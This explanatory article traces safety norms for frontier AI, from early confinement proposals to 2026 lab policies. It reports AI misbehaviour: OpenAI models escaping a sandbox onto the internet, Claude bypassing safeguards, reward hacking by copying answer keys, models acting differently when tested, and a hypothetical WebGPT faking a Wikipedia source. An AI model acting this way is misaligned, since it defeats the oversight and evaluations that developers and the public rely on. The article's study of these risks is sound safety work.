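# Safety norms for capable AI: internet access, tool use, memory and self-modification

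## What rules was capable AI supposed to be developed under?

Safety norms for capable AI are practices that people in the field expect developers to follow so that advanced systems do not cause serious harm or escape human control. A capable model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most advanced level of its time, which companies' documents call a "frontier model". The norms covered here concern whether such a model may use the internet, run programs, keep a memory between jobs, or rewrite itself. For decades some researchers advised against most of this. Developers later allowed it, and in October 2026 two of the leading ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, withdrew some of these permissions.

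Max Tegmark (2023) briefly set out the cautious view in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in TIME magazine on 25 April 2023. His "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI had four entries: don't teach it to code, don't connect it to the internet, don't give it a public API, and don't start an arms race. Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 shortly before the article appeared.

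The rule about code is based on a fear of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a better one. AI systems are software, so a system that can program already has one of the skills needed to design a better one. Tegmark took the argument from the mathematician Irving J. Good, who reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each round would need fewer humans, and Tegmark thought the time technology takes to double in power could shrink from years to weeks or hours. Some colleagues had objected that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to improve themselves quickly. Tegmark replied that Good never assumed the design would stay the same, and that a system could search for a better one.

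Tegmark argued for keeping AI offline because a powerful system should learn only what it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power. The third rule is about misuse. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's programs send requests to a model and receive its replies, and a public one lets anyone, including malicious people, build the model into their own software. The fourth rule governs the developers rather than the machine. Developers who are racing put speed ahead of safety, and none of them can stop the race alone.

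Tegmark argued that industry had broken all four rules and so had shown that it could not regulate itself, though he blamed competitive pressure more than bad intentions. He presented the rules as a summary of "conventional past wisdom" but cited no document in which researchers had agreed to them, so they may not have been as widely accepted as his argument suggests.

Tegmark made a longer version of the complaint in a nearly three-hour podcast interview with Lex Fridman, *The Case for Halting AI Development* (2023). A listener named Madhav posted notes on the interview under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Because the notes are a paraphrase, their most sweeping line, that developers were "violating all the reasonable safety norms", may be Madhav's wording and not Tegmark's.

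Besides code, the internet and the arms race, the notes record two complaints. The first is that people had taught AI systems to manipulate human psychology through social media recommendation software. The second is that people were letting advanced systems interact with and improve one another. Madhav's examples are AutoGPT, a program that keeps a language model working towards a goal by having it write its own next instructions, and the databases that hobbyists were attaching to models as makeshift long-term memory.

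An automatic transcript of part of the interview, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, supports the notes on code, the internet and psychology. In it, Tegmark credits the psychology rule to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He doesn't mention AutoGPT in that part, so the example may be Madhav's own. Tegmark also gives a second reason for keeping AI offline, which is that a system could visit websites, download things by itself and talk to people. This reason concerns what the system does, while the one in the TIME essay concerns what it learns.

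These two worries call for different precautions. A model that has never accessed a live website may still have learned from an enormous amount of text copied from the web, including books on persuasion. Cutting off its internet access prevents it from posting, buying, or submitting forms, but doesn't remove what it has already learned.

### One small job, step by step

Suppose someone asks an AI system to find out when the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened and to save the answer in a note.

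The central part of the system is the model, a program that takes in text and produces text a small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the many billions of numbers that developers set during training. The weights are stored in ordinary files. The Decoder noted in a report on OpenAI's security proposals that someone could steal those files and would then have the product of all the data and computing power that went into them.

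Developers first train the model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, adjusting its weights after each error. The model may learn the bridge's date (1890) this way, or it may learn a wrong one. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a person or a grading program scores the attempts. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The bridge question could be one of many thousands of these tasks.

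A model can earn a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the grading program checks only that the saved note contains "1890", a model that comes across the answer key in a neighbouring folder can copy it and get full marks. Training then strengthens the habit of looking for answer keys. In October 2026, Anthropic was removing or fixing training environments that had rewarded its models for working around restrictions on their tools, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

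A tool is any program the model can call, such as a search engine, a browser or a code interpreter (a program that runs code the model has written). The model cannot operate these by itself, so developers surround it with ordinary software, called the scaffold, which supplies its instructions, tools and memory. For the bridge question, the scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model calls for a search by outputting a line of text in an agreed format. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then outputs a request to open one of the pages and, after reading it, a request to save a file with the line "Forth Bridge: opened 1890". The scaffold writes the file, the model outputs its answer to the user, and the loop ends. A model that runs in such a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results,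 is called an agent.

Throughout the job the model produced only text, and the scaffold did everything that touched the outside world. A developer can therefore keep the agent offline by leaving the search engine off its list of tools and by giving the sandbox no network connection. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. The developer can also train the model not to go online without permission, but this depends on how well the model has learned to follow that rule. The first two methods should hold whatever the model outputs, as long as the software has no vulnerabilities, but sometimes it does. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test used a software vulnerability to get out of a sandbox and onto the open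 internet.

Even this small job shows how the practices on Tegmark's list overlap. Without a search engine, an agent that has a code interpreter and a network connection can still fetch the page by writing a few lines of code, so a rule against internet access does little without some control over code. The saved note is a simple form of memory. A later run may retrieve it, and if the date is wrong, the agent may treat the error as fact. Madhav's notes mention vector databases, which store passages according to their meaning, so an agent looking for Scottish railway bridges can find the note without matching its exact words. If the scaffold feeds the model's output back as its next instruction, as AutoGPT does, a person sets the goal once and the model writes every later step.

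### The same practice at different stages

Developers can grant a capable model a permission at one stage and withhold it at another. The first stage is training. Developers also evaluate the model repeatedly, setting it tasks to measure its abilities and behaviour. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. In internal deployment, a company uses its own model for its own work, before or without releasing it publicly. Public release can mean an app, an API, or publication of the weights. A company that offers its model over an API keeps the weights and can cut off a customer, but nobody can recall published weights once others have copied them. By Madhav's account, Tegmark already thought in 2023 that publishing the weights of systems like GPT-4 was too dangerous.

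In November 2026 OpenAI set out its own version of this sequence in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In the research stage, which includes training, the company allows no live internet access, meaning no requests to real websites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in training still get browsers and code environments, but inside an "offline world" of stored web pages. For example, an agent in training could look up the Forth Bridge, find a page about it and save a note without contacting a live site.

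Once the model enters internal deployment, OpenAI's employees can give it wider access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The public also gets live browsing through products such as Dots, an OpenAI agent that visits websites and uses apps on a person's behalf.

The strictest rule applies furthest from the public because, according to OpenAI, that is where it knows least about a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. After release, it relies more on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) and on controls in the surrounding system. Reward hacking is another concern, since a model can be rewarded for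 a successful trick during reinforcement learning and learn to repeat it.

The reasoning is sound, but it depends heavily on the reviews between stages, and a model may behave better in a test than it will later. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international scientific review, reports that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A good result before release is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave afterwards if it can recognise the test.

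Permissions also change within a stage. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters wherever models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later restored a narrower, more secure way to run code and assessed other workloads one at a time. The Tribune reported that Anthropic's October 2026 restriction covered live internet access in internal evaluations. Tegmark's second rule can therefore be back in force in a training cluster and still not apply to a browsing agent on a customer's laptop.

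### Norms, company policies and laws

Tegmark's list is a set of norms. People who think a developer has broken one can do little more than criticise the developer, unless the norm has other backing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a policy the company wrote for itself. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model still under development reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, Help Net Security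 reported.

In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines on cleaning up training data, isolating models and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. They apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out, and leave internal and external deployment to other rules.

OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. When it announced the framework, OpenAI wrote that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law currently requires. The framework's risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They cover internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

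If an OpenAI engineer let a half-trained frontier model look up the Forth Bridge on the live web in November 2026, the engineer would violate both Tegmark's norm and company policy. It is much harder to say whether anyone would be breaking a law, because the legal duties that OpenAI describes apply mainly to models it has already released.

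## Which safety practices have researchers recommended, and how far do they agree?

Before 2023, a fairly small group of researchers wrote in detail about confining powerful AI. Their work supports Tegmark's rule about the internet but provides very little support for his rule about code. Most of them also doubted that confinement would work for long.

### Confinement before 2022

The oldest work behind Tegmark's list contains a warning but no list of prohibitions. Good (1966) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage Tegmark quotes, Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A few years earlier, Good had been willing to let a machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger, and had wanted the United Nations to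 control a single machine to prevent conflict between rival ones. Good explained why self-improvement could be powerful but didn't advise against it.

A more cautious idea was to seal an AI inside hardware with a single text channel to its programmers, who would release it only once they were convinced it was safe. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued that this would fail against an AI more intelligent than people, because it would persuade the programmers to release it. "Humans are not secure," he wrote. He tested the claim twice in a private chat, playing the AI while a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and both volunteers let him out. Each had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse every request, and would have earned $10 in the first test or $20 in the second by holding out.

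The two sides agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge whether the same arguments would work on another person. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He was arguing against trusting a sealed box, but he did not favour an internet connection either. He wrote in his rules for later tests that a real AI could obviously use even read-only internet access to escape.

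The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that people should first create advanced AI inside a simulated world and study it there. Ideally nothing would leak out, but people learn something whenever they observe that world, and what they learn can influence them. An AI that knew about human psychology could exploit this, so Chalmers wanted as little information as possible to leak in. He concluded that a perfect seal was impossible and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. He still thought the method was worth using on earlier systems.

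Chalmers ended with seven maxims, which are closer to a "Don't-do-list" than anything Good wrote. They include going slowly, minimising the information that reaches the AI, and giving the first AIs an aversion to creating successors. None concerns programming. Chalmers thought that if the early systems proved benign, people might allow limited communication and later give the systems access to their own code.

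In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a confinement protocol that he hoped might delay harm while people benefited from the AI. The strictest form of the protocol leaves the AI with little useful work to do, because people may ask only questions that have two equally likely answers and that they could also answer independently. For example, someone could perhaps ask whether the Forth Bridge opened before or after a certain year, but only if they had another way to find out.

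In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed isolating an AI, limiting its abilities or information, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it behaves dangerously. He regarded all such controls as temporary aids while researchers worked out how to give an AI the right goals.

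### From thought experiments to engineering

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) gave the most practical early advice in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. They started from the theory that an AI with almost any goal will also try to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because these help it reach the goal. The theory may be wrong, but they thought it was a useful worst case to design for.

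Babcock and colleagues sorted precautions by how much they burden developers. Light containment means ordinary firewalls and sandboxes. Medium containment adds a modest burden, for example by supervising the system independently in real time or by stopping it from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment includes measures such as Yampolskiy's two-answer questions. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a race to reject heavy containment because whoever used it would fall behind.

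They envisaged a cluster of computers within one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. A trusted program on each computer would enforce the limits on the AI. They warned that disconnection alone would not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from tampering. Every major sandboxing product they checked in a public database of software flaws had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They therefore recommended several different layers of sandboxing, so that one flaw would not defeat the whole system. The OpenAI models that got out of a sandbox in July 2026 exploited the kind of weakness that had worried the researchers.

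Babcock and colleagues also wanted to limit what an AI learned. Their examples of sensitive material include personal information about the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the AI's own hardware and software. Tegmark's rule about the internet rests on a similar concern. But Babcock and colleagues noted that an AI meant to learn what people value needs information about their preferences, which also helps with manipulation.

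To guard against self-modification, they suggested a tripwire that could monitor the program as it ran and shut it down if it had changed itself. Another kind of tripwire would detect dangerous plans, such as a plan to deceive the developers, but they thought it was too early to design one because nobody knew how a future AGI would represent its plans. They also worried that developers would switch off tripwires that gave too many false alarms.

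Babcock and colleagues agreed with the sceptics that containment is not a long-term solution. They wanted it mainly so that researchers could test an AI and correct its faults before relying on it. In an earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), the same three researchers also expected prudent teams to do a lot of testing before use, but warned that the tests themselves might be unsafe.

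The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a Future of Life Institute conference in California in January 2017, had much wider backing. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures, but not a ban, on AI designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity. None of the 23 principles calls for keeping AI off the internet, stopping it from programming or erasing its memory.

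### A rule against programming

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) contains the clearest early recommendation on code. It gathers more than 50 ideas for confining AI, and one heading reads "Do not use the AI as a programmer". Alexey Turchin, like Tegmark later, was worried about self-improvement, and thought that an AI specialised in designing AI systems would be especially well prepared for it. The heading is weak evidence of a norm, because it is a short entry in a catalogue that deliberately ignores cost. The recommendation also came very late, as the paper is dated May 2021 and GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a programming assistant built on an OpenAI model, that June.

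Other researchers saw the danger but did not propose the same rule. Babcock and colleagues borrowed Bostrom's list of abilities that could make an AI powerful, which includes AI programming, but they recommended monitoring self-modification rather than withholding the skill. Tegmark may therefore have derived the rule "don't teach it to code" from Good's argument himself.

Turchin went further than most on the other practices too. He suggested resetting an AI's memory between tasks so it could not pursue long-term plans, and giving it an old, static copy of the internet instead of a live connection. OpenAI's "offline world" follows the same idea. He considered limits on self-improvement the main tool of confinement, and compared them to the controls that hold a nuclear reactor at a steady level. Learning is a form of improvement, so a complete ban would rule out machine learning. He would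 permit learning and small changes but restrict an AI's ability to rewrite its own code or build a new AI.

Turchin argued for using many precautions at once, partly on the basis of arithmetic. If 30 measures each have a 90% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is about 4% (0.9^30). Independence is a big assumption. Turchin acknowledged an objection, which he credited to Yudkowsky, that a sufficiently powerful AI might overcome or bypass every measure, in which case multiplying the probabilities would understate the risk.

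He also expected any containment to fail eventually, so he wanted people to use AGI as few times as possible. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, 1,000 uses carry about a 10% chance of at least one, and a million uses would produce about 100 on average. So the advice is of little use for a commercial product that answers millions of requests, unless the risk per request is far lower.

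Turchin thought that an AI without internet access would be of little use, and that a full containment system could cost billions of dollars. He thought such a system might also tempt its owners into more dangerous experiments, while less careful developers made faster progress.

### How much of the list was conventional wisdom?

Tegmark's rule about the internet has the best support. The researchers who designed confinement systems generally wanted isolation from outside networks, though they disagreed about how much it would achieve. The concern about self-improvement has equally clear sources, although researchers mostly recommend limits and monitoring. The rule against an arms race also has a source in another Asilomar principle, under which developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

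A rule against a public API is harder to find. Babcock and colleagues assumed that only a very small number of carefully screened people would deal directly with an AGI, which would exclude public access. But they worried that the AI would manipulate people, while Tegmark's rule is about people misusing the AI. Tegmark's four rules do not cover memory, which both Babcock's group and Turchin recommended limiting.

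The people who held these views were also closely connected. Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote three of the works above, and Turchin built on them. Tegmark's institute organised the Asilomar conference and partly funded Yampolskiy's work on the containment guidelines. Many other AI researchers did not think such precautions were urgent. Tegmark quotes Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, comparing worry about AI in 2016 to worry about overpopulation on Mars. "Conventional past wisdom" fairly describes what AI safety researchers thought about isolation, but it overstates the agreement in AI research as a whole, and there was hardly any conventional wisdom about programming.

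### Advice since 2023

In May 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues published a survey of expert opinion on what companies trying to build AGI should do. They invited 92 experts from those companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The experts rated 50 statements and on average agreed with all of them. Five practices each had 98% agreement: assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit models, restricting how people may use them, and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm.

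These figures are much better evidence of agreement than Tegmark's phrase, but the researchers chose whom to invite, and the 41 people who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic. Agreeing that companies should assess risk is also easier than agreeing on what result should stop a release.

Some of the early ideas reappeared in the survey as conditional recommendations. It included statements that companies should contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for example by keeping them disconnected from networks, and should pause development if they detect such capabilities. The advice on public access had almost reversed. Tegmark had warned against offering powerful AI through an API, while the survey proposed that companies strongly consider releasing powerful models only that way. The alternative to an API was now publishing the weights, which a company cannot take back.

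In December 2023 Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which takes it for granted that agents will use tools and act in the world. They proposed seven practices, and presented them as a starting point with many unanswered questions:

- **Check that the agent suits the task.** Developers and the businesses deploying an agent should test it in conditions like those it will face. A long job gives the agent many chances to go wrong, and a short test may miss rare failures.
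- **Limit its actions and require approval.** A person should authorise costly or irreversible steps, such as a large purchase. This works only if the person has the time and information to judge the request.
- **Set cautious defaults.** An agent should prefer the less disruptive way of doing a job and ask when it is unsure what the user wants.
- **Make its activity legible.** Users should be able to see what the agent has done and the reasoning it wrote down, though the written reasoning may not reflect what really produced the action.
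- **Monitor it automatically.** A second AI system can review more activity than people could, but it can make mistakes too.
- **Make it traceable.** An identifier could link an agent to the person or company responsible for it.
- **Keep it interruptible.** People should be able to stop an agent safely at any time, along with any other agents it has started.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in agents, so it is not surprising that its researchers preferred managing them to forbidding them. Still, the paper is more helpful than the confinement literature for dealing with an ordinary agent. An agent that looks up a bridge and saves a note would need little supervision under these practices. If it then tried to email the note to a thousand people, the limits on its actions should make it stop and ask.

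More recent international documents follow the same approach. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference of AI researchers in April 2025, divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. It records agreement about what to study and does not specify which permissions a model should have. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 describes combining several safeguards so that one failure need not lead to harm. It reviews evidence for governments and does not prescribe rules, so it is not evidence that its contributors agree on a particular limit.

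Much of this has roots in the older work. The 2017 guidelines include layers of protection, tripwires and testing, and Chalmers had already suggested widening an AI's access in steps. The biggest change is in how much control developers have over what an AI learns from. Babcock and colleagues assumed that researchers would control all the information from which a confined AI learned, but developers who train a model on web text give up most of that control. They can still test what the model can do, decide which tools it gets and watch how it uses them.

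This makes useful products possible, but it makes safety depend more on tests and monitors. If evaluators decide whether to connect a model to the network and they miss a dangerous ability, their mistake can put a dangerous model online, whereas a model with no connection would stay offline despite the same mistake. The disagreement over OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 model that could search the web, was partly about whether that risk was worth taking.

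Self-improvement is the area where some researchers still want a firm prohibition. In 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed a red line against any AI copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help, a stricter rule than the Asilomar principle.

| Practice | Early advice | Later advice |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Keep the AI off outside networks. Turchin would allow an old, stored copy of the web. | Contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, as the 2023 survey proposed. For other models, test first, then limit and monitor what they do. |
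| Tools and code | Use layered sandboxes, as Babcock and colleagues advised. Only Turchin clearly advised against using AI as a programmer. | Let agents use tools, but require approval for high-stakes actions, monitor them and keep them interruptible, as Shavit and colleagues proposed. |
| Memory | Stop the AI from accumulating information about its researchers, in the view of Babcock and colleagues, or reset its memory between tasks, in Turchin's. | Neither the 50 survey statements nor the seven agent practices include a separate rule on memory. |
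| Self-modification | Shut the AI down if it changes itself, as Babcock and colleagues suggested. Asilomar principle 22 asks for strict controls. | Test for dangerous capabilities and pause development if they appear. The 2024 red line forbids self-improvement without human approval and help. |

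## Why might internet access be dangerous, and why was it given?

Connecting an AI to the internet can mean training it on text copied from the web or letting it send requests to live websites. By 2021, developers had in practice accepted the first, training almost every large language model on web text. They had not yet settled whether a model should also use live websites when OpenAI built WebGPT.

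### What a model learns from web text

Tegmark worried that an AI could learn to manipulate people from what it reads, and so did Babcock's group. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, argues more broadly for caution about AI that learns models of humans. An AI that knew very little about people would have to learn a lot before it could trick them.

The problem, as Babcock and colleagues had noted, is that an AI can't learn what people value without learning about people. Supervising an AI also teaches it about its supervisors, because it learns what they reward. Its ignorance may not last either, since an AI general enough to learn new skills by itself could also learn about people. The proposal never suited language models, which are trained on text by and about people.

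*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such models have become. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

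Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points more than the control chat did, the tournament's best performers by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

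In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. Most of these effects wore off. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The researchers could not detect any effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

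This is good evidence that models can out-argue experts, at least in text chats between strangers who signed up for a study. It is much weaker evidence for keeping psychology books out of the training data. The researchers told the AI to persuade people with information, and its advantage seems to have come from how much it could supply rather than from any special insight into human weaknesses.

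Earlier experiments also suggest that a model's persuasiveness depends heavily on what developers do after its initial training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual did, but they also made the models less accurate.

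Manipulation is persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. They told it to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive anyone in another. The model could manipulate when told to, but using more of these tactics did not reliably change more minds. An evaluator therefore can't judge how dangerous a model is just by counting the manipulative tactics in its messages.

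### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out text on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could help with either medicine or weapons, before training their models. The models kept their general abilities but did poorly on questions that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. They also resisted further training meant to restore that knowledge, for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes).

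That resistance matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train it further. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) point out in *DETER* that people can quickly undo attempts to make a finished model forget something. They instead filtered the training data and repeatedly adjusted the model during its initial training to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. They tested the method on medical knowledge, using a fairly small model with a billion weights, and measured how much further training on medical text the model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. It needed over 20 times as much as it did after filtering alone.

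These results are encouraging for narrow technical subjects, but they probably don't carry over to persuasion. A filter can pick out a paper about viruses, but persuasion appears in adverts, speeches, novels and ordinary arguments. A model trained without any of these would be bad at much of what people want from it. Filtering also helps less if the model can go online, because it may be able to look up what the filter removed.

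### What WebGPT could do online

OpenAI gave WebGPT live internet access so that its answers would be up to date and easier to check. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3, an earlier language model, to use a text-only browser. At each step, the model received the question, the text on the current page and a summary of its previous actions, and had to reply with a single command. It could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, go back, or save a quotation as a reference. The browser ignored any other output. After at most 100 actions, the model wrote an answer based on the quotations it had saved.

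WebGPT could find out when the Forth Bridge opened by searching for the bridge, opening an encyclopedia article and quoting the date. It couldn't correct the article, post a comment or buy a train ticket, because it had no command for filling in a form.

The researchers first trained the model to copy people using the browser, from about 6,000 examples. They then asked people to compare pairs of answers, and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They used its scores for reinforcement learning. They also tried a simpler method of generating up to 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Their best version used this method without reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit, a discussion site, 69% of the time.

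The references helped the people judging the answers, who could check a claim against its source instead of researching the whole question. But references also make mistakes look more authoritative. In one test, WebGPT cited support for the idea that a wish can come true through the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues also warned that their training encouraged the model to choose sources that people would find convincing, even if those sources represented the evidence unfairly.

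They thought that access to forms could make this problem much worse, for example by letting a model edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source. Suppose WebGPT has written that the Forth Bridge opened in 1880 and can't find a page to support this. If it could submit forms, it could change the date on Wikipedia and then quote the article. The reward model might give the answer a high score because it cites a respectable source, and reinforcement learning would then make the trick more likely. This could happen even if the human demonstrators had never done anything like it, as long as the model came across the trick by chance during training. Other Wikipedia readers would also be left with the wrong date.

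Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT's side effects very low because it could only send searches and follow existing links. This restriction was sensible but didn't remove every risk. Following a link should only fetch a page, but on some badly designed sites it can log a user out or delete a file. A web page can also contain text that a model mistakes for instructions (prompt injection). And a sufficiently capable model might find a way to give itself more access. The researchers acknowledged this last possibility, citing a science-fiction novel, but thought WebGPT was far too weak to do it.

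Nakano and colleagues proposed that the more capable a model is, the stronger the evidence of safety a developer should need before giving it web access, "even at train time". A model that trains on live websites can already affect other people. They also suggested tripwire tests to detect early when a model is exploiting its access. They didn't specify what evidence would be enough or who should judge it, so a company could accept the principle and still make almost any decision about access.

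### The 2022 debate

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), Jacob Hilton explained some of the reasons for building WebGPT, a project he had helped lead. He wanted language models that rarely make avoidable false statements, partly as practice for making much more capable AI safe. He also replied to the objection that such research lets AI "out of the box". AI safety researchers argued about his reply on an online forum later that year.

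The critics did not think that GPT-3 was dangerous with a browser. They were worried about where the research would lead, and their argument went roughly like this:

1. Reinforcement learning on the live web rewards agency. A model scores well by choosing a series of actions that gets results, so training makes it more strategic.
2. The web is a bad place to learn this. A model can do so many things there that people can't supervise them all, and some of the effects are permanent.
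3. OpenAI is a leading company, and others will copy it with stronger models.
4. OpenAI should therefore avoid such research, or at least add much stronger safeguards and make it clear that the research has to stop soon.

The first premise only partly fits WebGPT. Its training included reinforcement learning with live internet access, but, as one defender pointed out, the scores reflected people's opinions of its answers and browsing rather than the long-term results of its actions on the internet. The premise would apply much better to an agent rewarded for completing long jobs on real websites.

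Hilton and the critics disagreed less about side effects than the argument might suggest. Hilton saw a "bright line" at training models on tasks that require real-world side effects, and thought people should think carefully before crossing it. WebGPT did not cross that line because its task was to read. The critics wanted to draw the line earlier, at any training on the live web.

Hilton expected the project to set a good precedent by getting a company used to assessing risks and monitoring models while mistakes still had small consequences. If a weak model learned to fake a source, it would do little damage and give other researchers a useful warning. The critics accepted that early warnings were valuable, but complained that OpenAI had not said clearly enough when this kind of research should end. Their complaint was reasonable, since the warning about stronger models took up only a few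 sentences near the end of a long paper. But Facebook's researchers had already tried something similar. About six months earlier, they had published a language model that used a search engine, though it could only send queries and read the results.

A deeper disagreement was whether keeping AI offline does much good. Hilton argued that a more capable AI needs less access to cause harm, so access limits would have to be very strict to make much difference, and strict limits burden researchers. Another defender went further, arguing that an AI clever enough to be dangerous with a browser would probably be dangerous without one, because it could use its access to the company's own systems or its role in developing new AI. A company that relied on isolation would also be in serious trouble if the AI escaped even once.

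The critics thought Hilton had drawn the wrong conclusion. They argued that if a little access is enough for an AI to do great harm, developers should restrict access more, even when this is inconvenient. They also thought partial limits could help by giving the AI fewer chances to learn about the outside world and how to influence people.

A very weak model can do little damage online, and an extremely capable one might escape from any sandbox, so isolation is most useful in between, when a model could do serious harm on the internet but can't get online by itself. Hilton considered the possibility of a period when models are at this stage, and was not persuaded that precedents like WebGPT would make it more dangerous. The critics replied that many plans for making AI safe relied on such a period, because researchers hoped to get help from AI systems they didn't fully trust while those systems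 were still unable to escape. The critics' case for isolation is strong if the period lasts for years, but isolation achieves little if it lasts only weeks.

The two sides also disagreed about the drawbacks of keeping AI offline. One defender argued that a model without a browser has to be more intelligent to do the same work, and that greater intelligence is the main source of danger, so a weaker model with more tools is safer than a stronger model with fewer. A critic answered that intelligence is not a single quantity. Developers might want an AI that is brilliant at one task and ignorant of how to influence people, and isolation could help keep it that way. This argument is less convincing for GPT-3, which had already learned from so much web text.

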